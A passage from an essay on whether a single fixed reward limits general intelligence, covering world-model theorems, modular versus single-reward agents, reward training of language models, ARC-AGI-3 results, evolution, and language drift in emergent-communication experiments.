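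In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, like the one in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, a policy that picks one action for each state takes about 46 bits to write down. A full description of that world consists of 1,900 independent probabilities, each of which could take many bits. So the best policy for one reward contains some information about the world, but far from all of it.

The amount is n log₂ m bits for every reward, which is exactly what it takes to write down the policy. The information is about what to do for the particular reward the agent is given, and much of it may be useless for another. So the equal amounts don't show that a paperclip maximiser must know as much as an agent with any other goal.

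The measure also depends on what the observer already knows. Suppose the machine has two possible actions and faces ten kinds of merchant, each of whom may wear a red or a blue coat. There are 20 states, so its policy carries 20 bits. If coat colour makes no difference, the machine could ignore it and follow ten rules, and an observer who already knew it was irrelevant would learn at most 10 bits. The theorem therefore measures how much someone who knew nothing would learn from the policy, not how much memory the agent needs.

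This result covers some agents that look only one step ahead. It is compatible with Richens and colleagues' finding that the choices of short-sighted agents put no limits on the probabilities, because a ranking is also information. Learning that letters work better than gifts rules out half of the possible worlds, but each individual probability could still take any value.

### Models that are accurate only where reward depends on them

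Richens and colleagues measure a model by how accurately it predicts the next state. A less demanding standard may be enough for an agent with one goal. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a model has to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. In 2020, Christopher Grimm and co-authors called a model "value equivalent" if it gives the right results in an agent's calculations of value, even if it is wrong about other things.

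Suppose the paperclip machine orders steel, which arrives by boat with probability 0.3, by cart with probability 0.5 and not at all with probability 0.2. A delivery is worth 1,000 paperclips however it arrives, so the order is worth 800 on average. A model in which steel comes by boat with probability 0.8 and never by cart also gives 800. That model is badly wrong about how the steel arrives, but the machine loses nothing by using it to decide whether to order.

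This is the best mathematical case for the sceptic's view that a single fixed goal limits an agent's general intelligence. The machine's goal doesn't require it to distinguish boats from carts, so its model would be useless to an agent with a different goal, such as running a harbour. More experience would not necessarily correct the error, because the error never reduces the number of paperclips the machine makes.

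But suppose the river freezes and the boats stop. The carts still run, so the order is now worth 500 paperclips, but its value in the faulty model is 0. If an order costs the equivalent of 200 paperclips, the machine will wrongly turn it down. A machine that has to plan for winter therefore needs to know how its steel travels, even though its goal hasn't changed. The more situations affect the reward, the fewer inaccurate models are good enough. Some may always be good enough, such as a model that is wrong only about the colour of the carts, which might never matter.

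### Which tasks make knowledge necessary

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) works out how an agent's tasks determine what it has to know. Unlike the theorem of Richens and colleagues, Nayebi's results require good performance only on average over a range of tasks. That condition suits an agent with one fixed reward, because the agent can earn a high total while doing badly at rare tasks.

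Consider a bet with two sides, whose chances of winning are ½ + m and ½ − m. If the agent picks the worse side with probability w, its chance of winning falls short of the best possible by the fraction

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

An agent that performs well must get the clear cases right, but it can be wrong about close ones. Suppose a merchant accepts an offer with probability 0.7. To come within 10 percent of the best possible success rate, an agent must bet on acceptance at least 82.5 percent of the time, so choosing at random is not good enough. But if the merchant accepts with probability 0.51, an agent that always makes the wrong bet falls short of the best rate by only about 4 percent.

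The same reasoning applies to memory. Suppose two merchants look alike today, but the machine insulted one of them last month. The insulted merchant will accept an offer with probability 0.3, and the other with probability 0.7. If the machine's memory does not distinguish them, it will win half of its bets on average, when it could have won 70 percent. No betting strategy can reduce this shortfall of about 29 percent. To do better, the machine must remember something that separates the two merchants. But if it never met an offended merchant, it could succeed without remembering insults.

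Even perfect bets may not reveal the actual probabilities. Nayebi constructs two worlds in which the same bets are best although the probabilities differ. An agent is forced to track the probabilities themselves only if its tasks include comparisons with known odds. Suppose it chooses ten times between relying on a merchant and playing a lottery, with the chance of winning rising from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. If it always makes the better choice, its choices reveal the merchant's probability of delivering to within 0.05. The paperclip machine would face similar choices if it had to weigh this merchant against other suppliers whose reliability it knew.

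In these results, how much an agent must model depends on which differences in the world change its best choice, by how much and how often, not on how many goals it has. A single goal can require broad knowledge if reaching it depends on many things, and an agent with many goals can remain ignorant if its tasks are narrow. A sceptic who thinks paperclips are too narrow a goal would need to show that some important knowledge hardly ever affects how many paperclips the machine can make. That cannot be settled by these theorems because it depends on facts about the world.

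None of these tasks requires an agent to know what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose letters and gifts each persuade half of all merchants. The same merchants might respond to both, or gifts might persuade only the merchants whom letters don't. Each action has the same probability of success in both cases, so an agent could predict the results of its actions perfectly and still not know whether a merchant who accepted after a letter would also have accepted after a gift. Nayebi proves that, in general, the probabilities don't determine the answers to such questions. Someone who agrees with Deutsch that intelligence depends on explanation might consider this a serious gap, but it is no greater for an agent with one goal than for an agent that can pursue all the goals in the theorems.

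### Learning, limited memory and new uses

All these theorems assume an agent that already performs well, and they do not show that training on a reward will produce one. The kitchen robot that settles for tidying in silence never needs a model of how children respond to words. The theorems are more useful for ruling out shortcuts. Richens and colleagues conclude that no method can train an agent to handle a wide range of long tasks unless the agent learns a model of its world. If part of the world is too unpredictable or complicated to model, an agent cannot be reliably good at long tasks there, whatever its goals.

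Real agents also have limited memory. Suppose an agent with the named-bit reward can store only one bit. If it stores the first bit and guesses when the light names another, it will be right two thirds of the time. If it instead stores whichever value appears at least twice among the three bits, it will be right three quarters of the time. But if we then switched to the first-bit reward, this agent would still be right only three quarters of the time on trials it had already seen, while an agent that had stored the first bit would always be right. Memory is always scarce in a world as complicated as ours, so the goal has a large effect on what an agent keeps.

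An agent's model of the world can leave out rare events. For a perfect agent that handles goals of depth 101, the bound proved by Richens and colleagues allows an error of about 0.014 in the modeled probability of an event whose true probability is 0.01. Because the possible error is larger than the probability itself, the agent could behave as if the event never happened. This might be harmless if the event is a late delivery, but not if it is an accident that could destroy the factory.

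The hardest question is whether an agent could put its knowledge to new uses. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains a model, but they note that this doesn't prove the agent uses it to plan. They extract the model from outside, by giving the agent many goals and calculating probabilities from its choices. The agent itself may have no way to do this.

Suppose an agent with the named-bit reward remembers all three bits and has a separate rule for each signal from the light. If we ask it whether the first and third bits are the same, it remembers enough to answer but has no rule for comparing them. If we rewarded correct answers and let it practise, it would need to learn just one new rule, whereas an agent that had kept only the first bit would have to guess. A single fixed goal can therefore leave an agent with knowledge that would serve other goals, but how easily it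 could learn to use that knowledge depends on its learning method, which the theorems do not describe.

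## What trained systems show about one objective and breadth

The theorems about world models leave open whether training on one objective produces agents that perform well, and experiments have begun to answer this. Most of these experiments test the claim about training objectives and provide much less evidence about agents with one final goal.

### From one game to many worlds

Programs trained only to win at a board game fit the sceptic's claim best. AlphaZero plays Go very well but cannot answer a question about steel, because it only takes in board positions and outputs moves. This narrowness need not come from having a single objective. If AlphaZero's designers had also rewarded short games and elegant positions, it would have had three objectives and still been able to play only Go.

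In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind instead varied the world, training agents in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional space of automatically generated worlds and multiplayer games. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations, and each generation learned partly from the previous generation's best agent. They failed completely on only a small percentage of the tasks kept out of training, and the paper describes those tasks as impossible for humans too.

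A successor, AdA, could also improve at a new task while attempting it. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), researchers gave AdA and a group of human players several attempts at each of 30 hand-written tasks that were not in AdA's training. Median scores rose with more attempts at about the same rate for AdA and the humans. AdA also improved with more attempts on over 80 percent of a wider set of test tasks.

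In both projects an agent tries to raise one number, but what raises it differs from task to task, much as it does for the agent whose light indicates a different bit each time. The results support Silver and colleagues' view that a varied world can make an agent with a scalar reward versatile. They also show how much that versatility depends on the world. An agent that only plays games in a simulated space, for example, has no reason to learn a human language, however many games it plays.

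Developers now use a similar method on language models, which already have a language. *ReSyn* (2026) describes training a model across many synthetic environments, each with its own questions and its own program for checking answers. The reward is 1 if the program accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. This objective is fixed and expressed as one number, but one program might require a valid plan and another a solved puzzle. A sceptic could fairly say that the breadth comes from whoever or whatever generates the environments. Silver and colleagues would probably agree, since they think breadth always comes largely from the environment.

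### One combined reward or several separate ones

The XLand experiments don't show whether several rewards would have worked better than one. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared the two directly in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. They built a small grid world with four resources, which can be thought of as food, water and so on, each most plentiful in a different place. The agent had an internal level for each resource, which started at 0.5 and had a target of 5. Standing where a resource was plentiful raised its level, while the other levels slowly fell. The agent could see only its immediate surroundings and its own levels, and it had 30,000 steps to learn.

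One version of the agent received a single reward for reducing its overall need, which Dulberg and colleagues defined as

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴),

where each d is the distance of one level from its target. The reward for a step was D before the step minus D after it. If food is 2 away from its target, water is 1 away and the other levels are perfect, D is about 4.12. Bringing food to within 1 of its target earns 2.71, but correcting water completely earns only 0.12. This reward therefore makes food worth more to a hungrier agent, which a sum with fixed weights cannot do.

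The other version had four modules. Each module received a reward for just one level and learned to estimate how good each possible move was for that level. The agent added up the four estimates for each move and usually chose the move with the highest total. Both versions had roughly 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

The agent with one reward learned to keep all four levels near their targets, but it took longer than the modular agent and overshot at first. It also did better with more random movement at the start, whereas the modular agent matched or beat the best single-reward agents with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's actions help the others explore. When the agent moves to reduce thirst, the module for food gets data from places that its own actions would not have led to.

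Halfway through training, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one level at 20, far outside the range the agents had experienced. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, but the change badly disrupted the single-reward agent's control of them, which did not clearly recover.

The formula for D may explain part of that failure. A level stuck at 20 is 15 away from its target, and 15⁴ is 50,625, so D cannot fall below 225. Correcting another level that is 1 away from its target then raises the reward by only about 0.002, compared with 1 if every other level were on target. The agent therefore loses nearly all its incentive to meet its remaining needs. Summing the squared distances would also produce a single number, but one stuck level would not shrink the reward for correcting the others. The experiment shows a weakness in one way of combining needs, not in all scalar rewards.

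The team's follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), tested modular agents in various simulated environments. The agents again explored without prompting and coped better with change, and they kept working well as the number of conflicting needs grew. The paper attributes these advantages partly to how efficiently a modular agent represents its situation. It is therefore unclear whether the benefit comes from separate rewards or separate modules.

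Modules can also help when they divide up the work of one task rather than represent different needs. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, agents had separate modules for keeping track of their situation, estimating value and choosing actions in a navigation task. They learned faster than agents with less specialised parts and did better on new variations of the task. The less specialised agents still did worse on those variations after ten times as much training. Some of the advantage that Dulberg and colleagues found might therefore be available to an agent with a single reward and a better architecture.

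Even the modular agent reduces its needs to one number before it moves, by adding up the modules' estimates. It differs from the single-reward agent mainly in combining them later. These experiments support the practical advice of Vamplew and colleagues, because separate rewards made learning faster and more robust, but they did not reveal a kind of problem that the single-reward agent could never solve.

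### Why predicting text amounts to many tasks

The best evidence that one training objective can produce breadth comes from language models. In next-token prediction, a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. If it gave probability p to the piece that actually came next, its loss is

−log₂ p bits,

and training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible. The rule stays the same for every line of text, but what a model needs to know to do well varies enormously.

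An invoice in the training text might read "12 boxes of paperclips at $3 a box, total $", followed by 36. A model that predicts only that a two-digit number comes next might assign equal probability to all 90 possibilities, for a loss of about 6.5 bits, while a model that can multiply has a loss close to zero. Elsewhere in the text, translating reduces the loss when a French sentence comes just before its English translation, following a plot reduces it when a detective is about to name the murderer, and finding bugs reduces it when a programmer explains why some code crashed. The text so far also indicates which ability is useful, just as the light indicates which bit to recall, so training encourages a single network to learn all of them.

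The incentive to learn a particular skill may be tiny. If a calculation like the one on the invoice appeared once in a million pieces of text, being able to do it would lower the average loss by only 0.0000065 bits. Learning to multiply would lower the loss more if it also helped predict recipes, bank statements and homework. Training therefore favours widely applicable abilities, but it isn't guaranteed to find them.

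A base model, which has gone through this first stage of training but not the later ones, shows what prediction can achieve. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports results for Qwen3-14B-Base, a fairly small base model. It scored 60 percent on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, 43 percent on difficult science questions, 68 percent on a test of common sense and 69 percent on a test of following instructions. But it scored only about 10 percent on questions asked in the course of a conversation and 11 percent on planning.

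These results count against Deutsch's view that programmers must give up training towards a testable objective to get general intelligence, unless he is right that general intelligence also requires the ability to revise one's goals. The accuracy scores do not measure that ability.

A sceptic could also argue that the model's breadth comes from the millions of people who wrote its training text. They were trying to sell things, comfort each other, win arguments and prove theorems, so the model learns from the results of many goals even though its own training has only one. This is a reason to doubt that prediction would have produced anything similar in a world without people, but it does not show that the single objective held the model back. Training on that objective was enough for the model to absorb much of what those people knew.

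### Unfamiliar problems

People rarely use a base model directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes two kinds of further training. In one, developers use people's preferences to build a model that calculates rewards, then train the language model to give responses people prefer. In the other, the reward depends on whether a program finds the answer correct, for example by running tests on code. Each kind of training has its own objective, so the finished model has been trained on several in turn. It is therefore less direct evidence about a single training objective than a base model is, although it is usually much more capable.

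A demanding test of how such models handle unfamiliar problems is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules, and even the aim, by playing. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people without prior knowledge solved all 135 environments. A model's score on each level is

(human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1,

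where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 scores just 1 percent on that level, even though it solves it.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a set-up that also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. It turned unfamiliar games into short sets of logical rules and made up its own shorthand for keeping track of them.

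The difference between Astra's two scores has more to do with memory than with objectives. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and summarize what had happened. A model can therefore score low on ARC-AGI-3 because it lost its earlier reasoning, even if its training had left it able to solve the game.

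The games may no longer be as unfamiliar as they were. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and may have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out later still. In an extreme case of narrow preparation, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on one ARC-AGI-3 environment with software hand-built for the purpose, but 0 percent on an unfamiliar one.

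Even allowing for some practice on similar puzzles, these results make it hard to argue that systems trained on fixed objectives cannot work out what to aim for in a new situation. They do not show that such a system can question its final goal, if it has one. ARC-AGI-3 would give a bad score to a player who gave up on winning mid-game, as Deutsch thinks a general intelligence could, so the test penalises the freedom he considers essential.

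### Training on mathematics alone

Deutsch's claim that a single channel makes a thinker worse at everything unforeseen could be tested by taking a system with broad abilities, rewarding it for only one kind of success and seeing what happens to its other abilities. Huan and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one copy on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer. They trained another copy on the same problems to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, after removing any that ended in a wrong answer.

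| Average score on four tests (percent) | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitated worked solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The tests of other reasoning cover science, programming, planning and medicine. The remaining tasks involve conversation, common sense, following instructions and spotting invented facts. (Huan and colleagues print 60.0 as the rewarded copy's average for other reasoning, but the four scores they list average 51.0.)

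The rewarded copy practised only mathematics but improved in all three groups. The averages overstate how general the improvement was. About two thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from the planning test, where the copy's score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Its average on the other three reasoning tests rose from 36.6 to 46.2, and its score for following instructions rose only from 69.2 to 70.0. The imitating copy also improved on the planning test, to 68.6. Mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught both copies that much about planning, so the copies may instead have learned to think a problem through and finish with a usable answer.

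Huan and colleagues also summarise transfer with an index that divides the average percentage gain on other tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics. The rewarded copy's index for the non-reasoning tasks is 29.3. Almost nine tenths of this comes from the conversation test, because a rise from 10.0 to 28.2 counts as a 182 percent gain. Training on mathematics probably preserved the model's other abilities and improved some of them, but the index is weak evidence that it made the model much more general.

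Imitation did far more damage, lowering the imitating copy's score for following instructions from 69.2 to 42.3 and its score for spotting invented facts from 35.7 to 2.3. A score that close to zero looks more like a failure to answer in the expected form than a loss of knowledge. Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 existing models and found that most had not carried their gains in mathematics over to other fields. Models trained with rewards were usually better at carrying gains over than models trained by imitation, whatever their size or family.

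One possible explanation is that a model trained with rewards practises on its own attempts, so it changes less than a model that has to copy someone else's. Huan and colleagues found smaller changes in the rewarded copy's choice of words and internal activity. On mathematics problems, its internal activity shifted by 8.5 on their measure, compared with 19.2 for the imitating copy. But on the non-reasoning tasks, where the two copies' scores differed most, the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, so the size of the shift cannot fully explain the difference in scores.

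The experiment is evidence against the simplest version of Deutsch's claim, because rewarding the model for one kind of success did not make it worse at other things. But the model already had broad abilities before this training, which only had to preserve them. A program that started with a reward for correct mathematics and no human text might never have acquired those abilities.

### Whether rewards add anything new

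A reward might also improve a model's scores while reducing the range of ideas it tries. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts.

Which of two models scores higher can depend on how many attempts they get. One model might always solve half the problems in a test and never solve the other half, while a second has a 2 percent chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With one attempt per problem, they would average 50 percent and 2 percent. With 128 attempts, if one success is enough to count a problem as solved, the first would still score 50 percent, but the second would average about 92 percent.

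Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. They compared base models with copies rewarded for correct answers in mathematics, programming or problems with images. The rewarded copies did better when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its rewarded copy when each had 128 attempts. During a separate training run, the share of practice problems that a model solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share it could solve in 256 attempts gradually fell.

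Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems the models had solved. In one set, the base model had found the right answer to 25 of these problems, and at least one of its solutions was valid for 24 of them. The rewarded model had valid solutions for 23 out of 25. On another test, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems the rewarded model could solve.

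The training method makes this result less surprising. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the usual method scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. If all of them fail, they score the same and the model learns nothing from them. When each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a group of eight will all fail more than 99 percent of the time. The training therefore mostly strengthens methods that already work occasionally. The paper adds that rewards are especially rare when the subject or style of reasoning is unfamiliar to the model, which is where a new idea would be most useful.

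This is the closest any of these experiments comes to supporting Deutsch's argument that a fixed criterion closes off ideas unlikely to meet it. The model is rewarded for a correct answer and gets nothing extra for a second way of reaching it, so the reward doesn't encourage it to keep an unusual method that rarely works. But a designer could reward a group of attempts whenever at least one succeeds. That reward would still be fixed and still be one number, and it would encourage the model to try different methods. The loss of variety is therefore a fault in this particular objective, and not necessarily in every fixed objective.

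Yue and colleagues leave open the possibility that reinforcement learning can add abilities. They contrast their results with Go, where programs discovered new strategies, and suggest that language models may need better exploration, more training or repeated interaction with an environment. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds in its title that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. A curriculum is a planned sequence of problems, often from easier to harder. It could plausibly help because a model that has mastered a slightly easier problem may succeed at a hard one often enough to learn from it.

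The models that Yue and colleagues tested are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. A base model from 2024 seems very unlikely to produce such a proof in a few hundred attempts. But Sol may also have benefited from better base training, so only a comparison with its own base model could show how much the rewards contributed.

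Yue and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning could solve problems that its base model could not, even with many attempts, but Huan and colleagues found that imitation damaged abilities outside mathematics. The studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a system may need other people's ideas to extend the range of problems it can solve, and rewards to solve them reliably. That fits Henrich's example of seal hunting better than it fits Sutton's view that imitation is a small addition to trial and error.

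### Evolution

Language models learned from people who could already talk, whereas evolution produced human language without any existing speakers to learn from. If natural selection counts as training on one objective, human beings are therefore important evidence that a single objective can be enough to produce general intelligence and command of language.

A sceptic can answer that evolution does not have an objective in the way that a training process does. Nobody scores each animal and adjusts its genes to raise the score. The traits that help an animal leave more copies of its genes also keep changing with the climate, predators, diseases and the behaviour of other animals. Reproductive success is therefore a looser fit for the idea of a fixed objective, but defenders of single rewards can accept much of this point because they also expect the variety to come from the world.

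Evolution shows that one criterion can produce breadth, but it is much weaker evidence that one usually will. The same process produced bacteria and sea squirts, which have done well without language. For most organisms, a narrow set of abilities has been good enough. If every species counts as one result, general intelligence with language is very rare, and nobody knows how much it depended on unusual circumstances. The human case therefore doesn't show that a developer who chose one objective and a rich world should expect the same outcome.

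Evolution has a single criterion, but the animals it produced have many drives, such as hunger, thirst, fear and curiosity, and do not pursue that criterion itself. *Having multiple selves* suggests that the advantages of separate modules may explain why people have long described themselves as having several selves. If so, evolution produced agents with many drives because such agents learn and adapt better, as Vamplew and colleagues would expect.

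But animals may instead have many drives because creatures that began with very little intelligence had no other workable starting point. An animal could not learn what to eat from the number of its great-grandchildren, because it would be dead before they could be counted, whereas hunger and taste respond within minutes or hours. To pursue copies of its genes as a final goal, an animal would also need to understand something about inheritance, and its ancestors had to survive for hundreds of millions of years before any animal could. If so, the drives don't show what an agent could do with one final goal if it were already intelligent enough to see what the goal required.

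## What happens to language when only success at a task is rewarded

Silver and colleagues argue that an agent would learn to make requests and give warnings because they bring reward. Even if they are right, the agent might not use a language we know. The first human speakers had nobody to copy, and today's languages have different words for almost everything. Similarly, in small-scale experiments, rewarding agents for success at a task can make them communicate, but it gives them no reason to use our words, and it can lead agents that start with English away from it.

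### Six codes that pay the same

Suppose a lookout can see whether a shipment of steel is coming by boat, by cart or not at all, and the three are equally likely. She raises a red, yellow or blue flag. A clerk who sees only the flag has to say how the steel is coming, if at all, and both earn 1 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong.

A code assigns one flag to each state. There are three choices for each state, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 codes. If the clerk learns the best response to whichever code the lookout uses, their success depends only on how many different flags the code uses:

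| Flags used | Number of codes | Best possible success |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 6 | 100 percent |
| Two | 18 | 67 percent |
| One | 3 | 33 percent |

The six codes that use a different flag for every state all earn the same reward, which is more than any other code earns. Suppose everyone else in the harbour uses red for a boat, yellow for a cart and blue for neither. A lookout and a clerk who learned only from their own successes would be no more likely to settle on this code than on any of the other five. An outsider who read their flags by the harbour's code would be right a third of the time on average, which is no better than guessing.

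A larger reward or longer training would not help, because all six codes would still earn the same reward. With ten states and ten signals, there are 3,628,800 perfect codes. Something other than the pair's success has to favour the human code, such as examples of human speech, a penalty for departing from it, or a listener who already uses the code.

### Whether invented codes work like a language

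A code with the wrong words could still have the structure of a human language. We can describe a green dotted square without having seen one because we have a word for each property and can combine the words. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) tested whether invented codes work this way.

Kottur and colleagues trained two agents in a world of 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. The first agent saw an object. The second had to find out two of its properties, such as colour and shape, over two rounds of sending a symbol and getting one back. The symbols had no meaning at the start. Both agents received a reward of 1 if the second agent named both properties correctly and −10 otherwise. They practised on 80 percent of the objects, and the researchers tested them on the rest.

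| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer has a memory? | Familiar objects (percent right) | New objects (percent right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100 | 25.6 |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100 | 38.5 |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100 | 74.4 |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the question and sent a pair of symbols that stood for the whole object, so the agents had no code for objects they had not seen. With fewer symbols, the questioner's first symbol indicated which two properties it needed, and the answerer's two replies identified the answer only when combined, since the second meant nothing by itself.

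A code with reusable parts appeared only when the answerer was limited to four symbols and could not remember the first round. Under those limits, the questioner used one symbol to ask about colour, another for shape and a third for style. The reply "1" always meant blue after the question about colour and triangle after the question about shape. The test used only about 13 new objects, but the differences were large.

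The reward was the same in all three versions, and the agents earned nearly all of it in training whichever kind of code they invented, so it was the limits on the channel that determined the kind of code. Someone who agrees with Silver and colleagues could fairly object that this world had too little variety. The agents met the same 51 or so objects again and again, so a memorised list was good enough. If they had constantly met new combinations, the reward itself would have favoured a code with reusable parts. A memorised list fails on anything new, so it also fails Descartes's test of being able to answer whatever anyone says.

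Other features of human language may need other pressures. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) cites a finding by Rahma Chaabouni and co-authors that codes invented by agents do not follow the human habit of using shorter words for things that come up often. One likely reason is that these agents lose nothing by sending long messages, whereas people need their time for other things.

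Even a code with all the right structure would not be English. Lazaridou and colleagues had one agent describe one of two similar pictures so that another agent could pick it out. When the agents invented their own code, the listener chose correctly 98 percent of the time. People who read the same messages chose correctly 50 percent of the time, no better than chance.

### Agents that start with English

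Engineers can avoid this problem at first by training an agent to imitate people before they reward it for success. The rewards may then undo some of what it has learned, which researchers call language drift.

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided books, hats and balls between them. Each person had private values for the items, worth 10 points in total, and neither got anything if they failed to agree. A model that imitated these conversations wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. Lewis and colleagues then had it practise against a copy of itself, with its points as the reward. When both copies learned, their messages diverged from human language, so the researchers let only one copy learn and gave it one update on human conversations after every four updates for reward.

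These precautions kept the language close to English. Perplexity, a measure of how much a model is surprised by what people actually write, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues point out that even this small change may reflect different bargaining decisions and not worse English. But the agent had learned to bargain with its frozen partner more than with people:

| | Agent's points against the imitator | Agent's points against people | Deals with people (percent) |
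|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5 |
| Imitation, then reward | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3 |
| Imitation, with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1 |
| Both reward and planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2 |

The versions with planning simulated how the conversation might continue after each of ten possible messages, and sent the most promising one. The version with both reward and planning often repeated the same demand in different words, which worked on the imitator but made people walk away. It also tended to open with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, so although it still used English words, "deal" no longer reliably meant that it had agreed. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had learned from the human conversations that these phrases usually come near the end, when partners rarely go on arguing.

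The precautions in *Deal or No Deal?* hid most of the drift. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measures it directly. One agent translated French captions into English, and a second agent translated that English into German. Both had already learned to translate from human examples. The researchers then rewarded the first agent based on the probability the second assigned to the correct German, given the first agent's English. No part of the reward depended on the quality of the English itself. Meanwhile, the second agent learned from the German captions. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure out of 100 how closely a translation matches a human one.

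| | French to English | French to German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, for the German alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Extra reward for likely English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Extra rewards for likely English and for matching the picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

The English score fell by more than half while the German score rose. One message about an old man in a black jacket left out the man and ended by repeating the word "table", yet the second agent still produced the German for "man". In one run, the agents began using "punk" for "child". "Punk" appeared in 15 of the 35 captions where a person had written "child", although nothing in the training data connected the two words.

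Much of the gain in German came from letting the second agent learn. Letting the English change too added only about two points, and the agents did better still when extra rewards kept the English in place. So the drift was not the best way to earn the reward. English was already a good code for describing pictures, and agents trained on the reward alone, free to try any string of words, drifted to a code that earned less. In the flag game, by contrast, the reward does not favor one code over another.

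In the picture game, by contrast, the invented code was the most successful of all when used with the agent that had learned it. A reward can therefore lead agents away from English either because another code earns more reward or because the training method searches badly. Better training methods might fix the second problem but would make the first worse.

### Drift that leaves the grammar intact

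Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift:

- *Structural drift.* The messages stop being grammatical. A speaker that learned to write captions and then trained on reward alone produced "it is camping camping" and went on repeating the last word.
- *Semantic drift.* The messages no longer match what they describe. One speaker used "tree" for the ground.
- *Pragmatic drift.* The messages are good English and true, but the listener takes them to mean something that a person would not.

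Pragmatic drift is the hardest kind to detect. To isolate it, Lazaridou and colleagues let a speaker agent choose only from captions that people had written, so that it could not write bad English or say anything false about the picture. Once, it chose "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. A human listener could only have guessed which picture was meant, but the speaker's partner picked the right one. The two agents had apparently come to use the sentence for some other difference, such as the colour of the hat or the brightness of the picture.

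The gap widened when the reward could change more of the two agents. When it could change only the choice of caption, the partner was right 88 percent of the time and people 92 percent. When it could also change how both agents processed the pictures, the partner's score rose to 96 percent and people's fell to 88 percent. People make private agreements about words too, but a person who says "the usual" to a waiter generally knows that a stranger would not understand it.

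### Imitation first, reward second

Some researchers hoped to let agents invent a language and then teach them to translate it into a human language. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues compared this order with the reverse in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (2020). They found that when examples of the target language were limited, agents did better if they learned from all of the examples before practising with each other for reward.

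The flag game shows why. Suppose the lookout and the clerk first learn from the harbour staff that red means a boat and yellow means a cart. Only one of the six perfect codes fits both examples, so the reward will lead them to use blue to mean neither, as everyone else does. But suppose they have already invented a code in which yellow means a boat, blue means a cart and red means neither. If the lookout then learns that red means a boat, she will raise red both when there is a boat and when there is neither. Learning a correct word has made her harder to understand, and she will have to unlearn the rest of her code as well.

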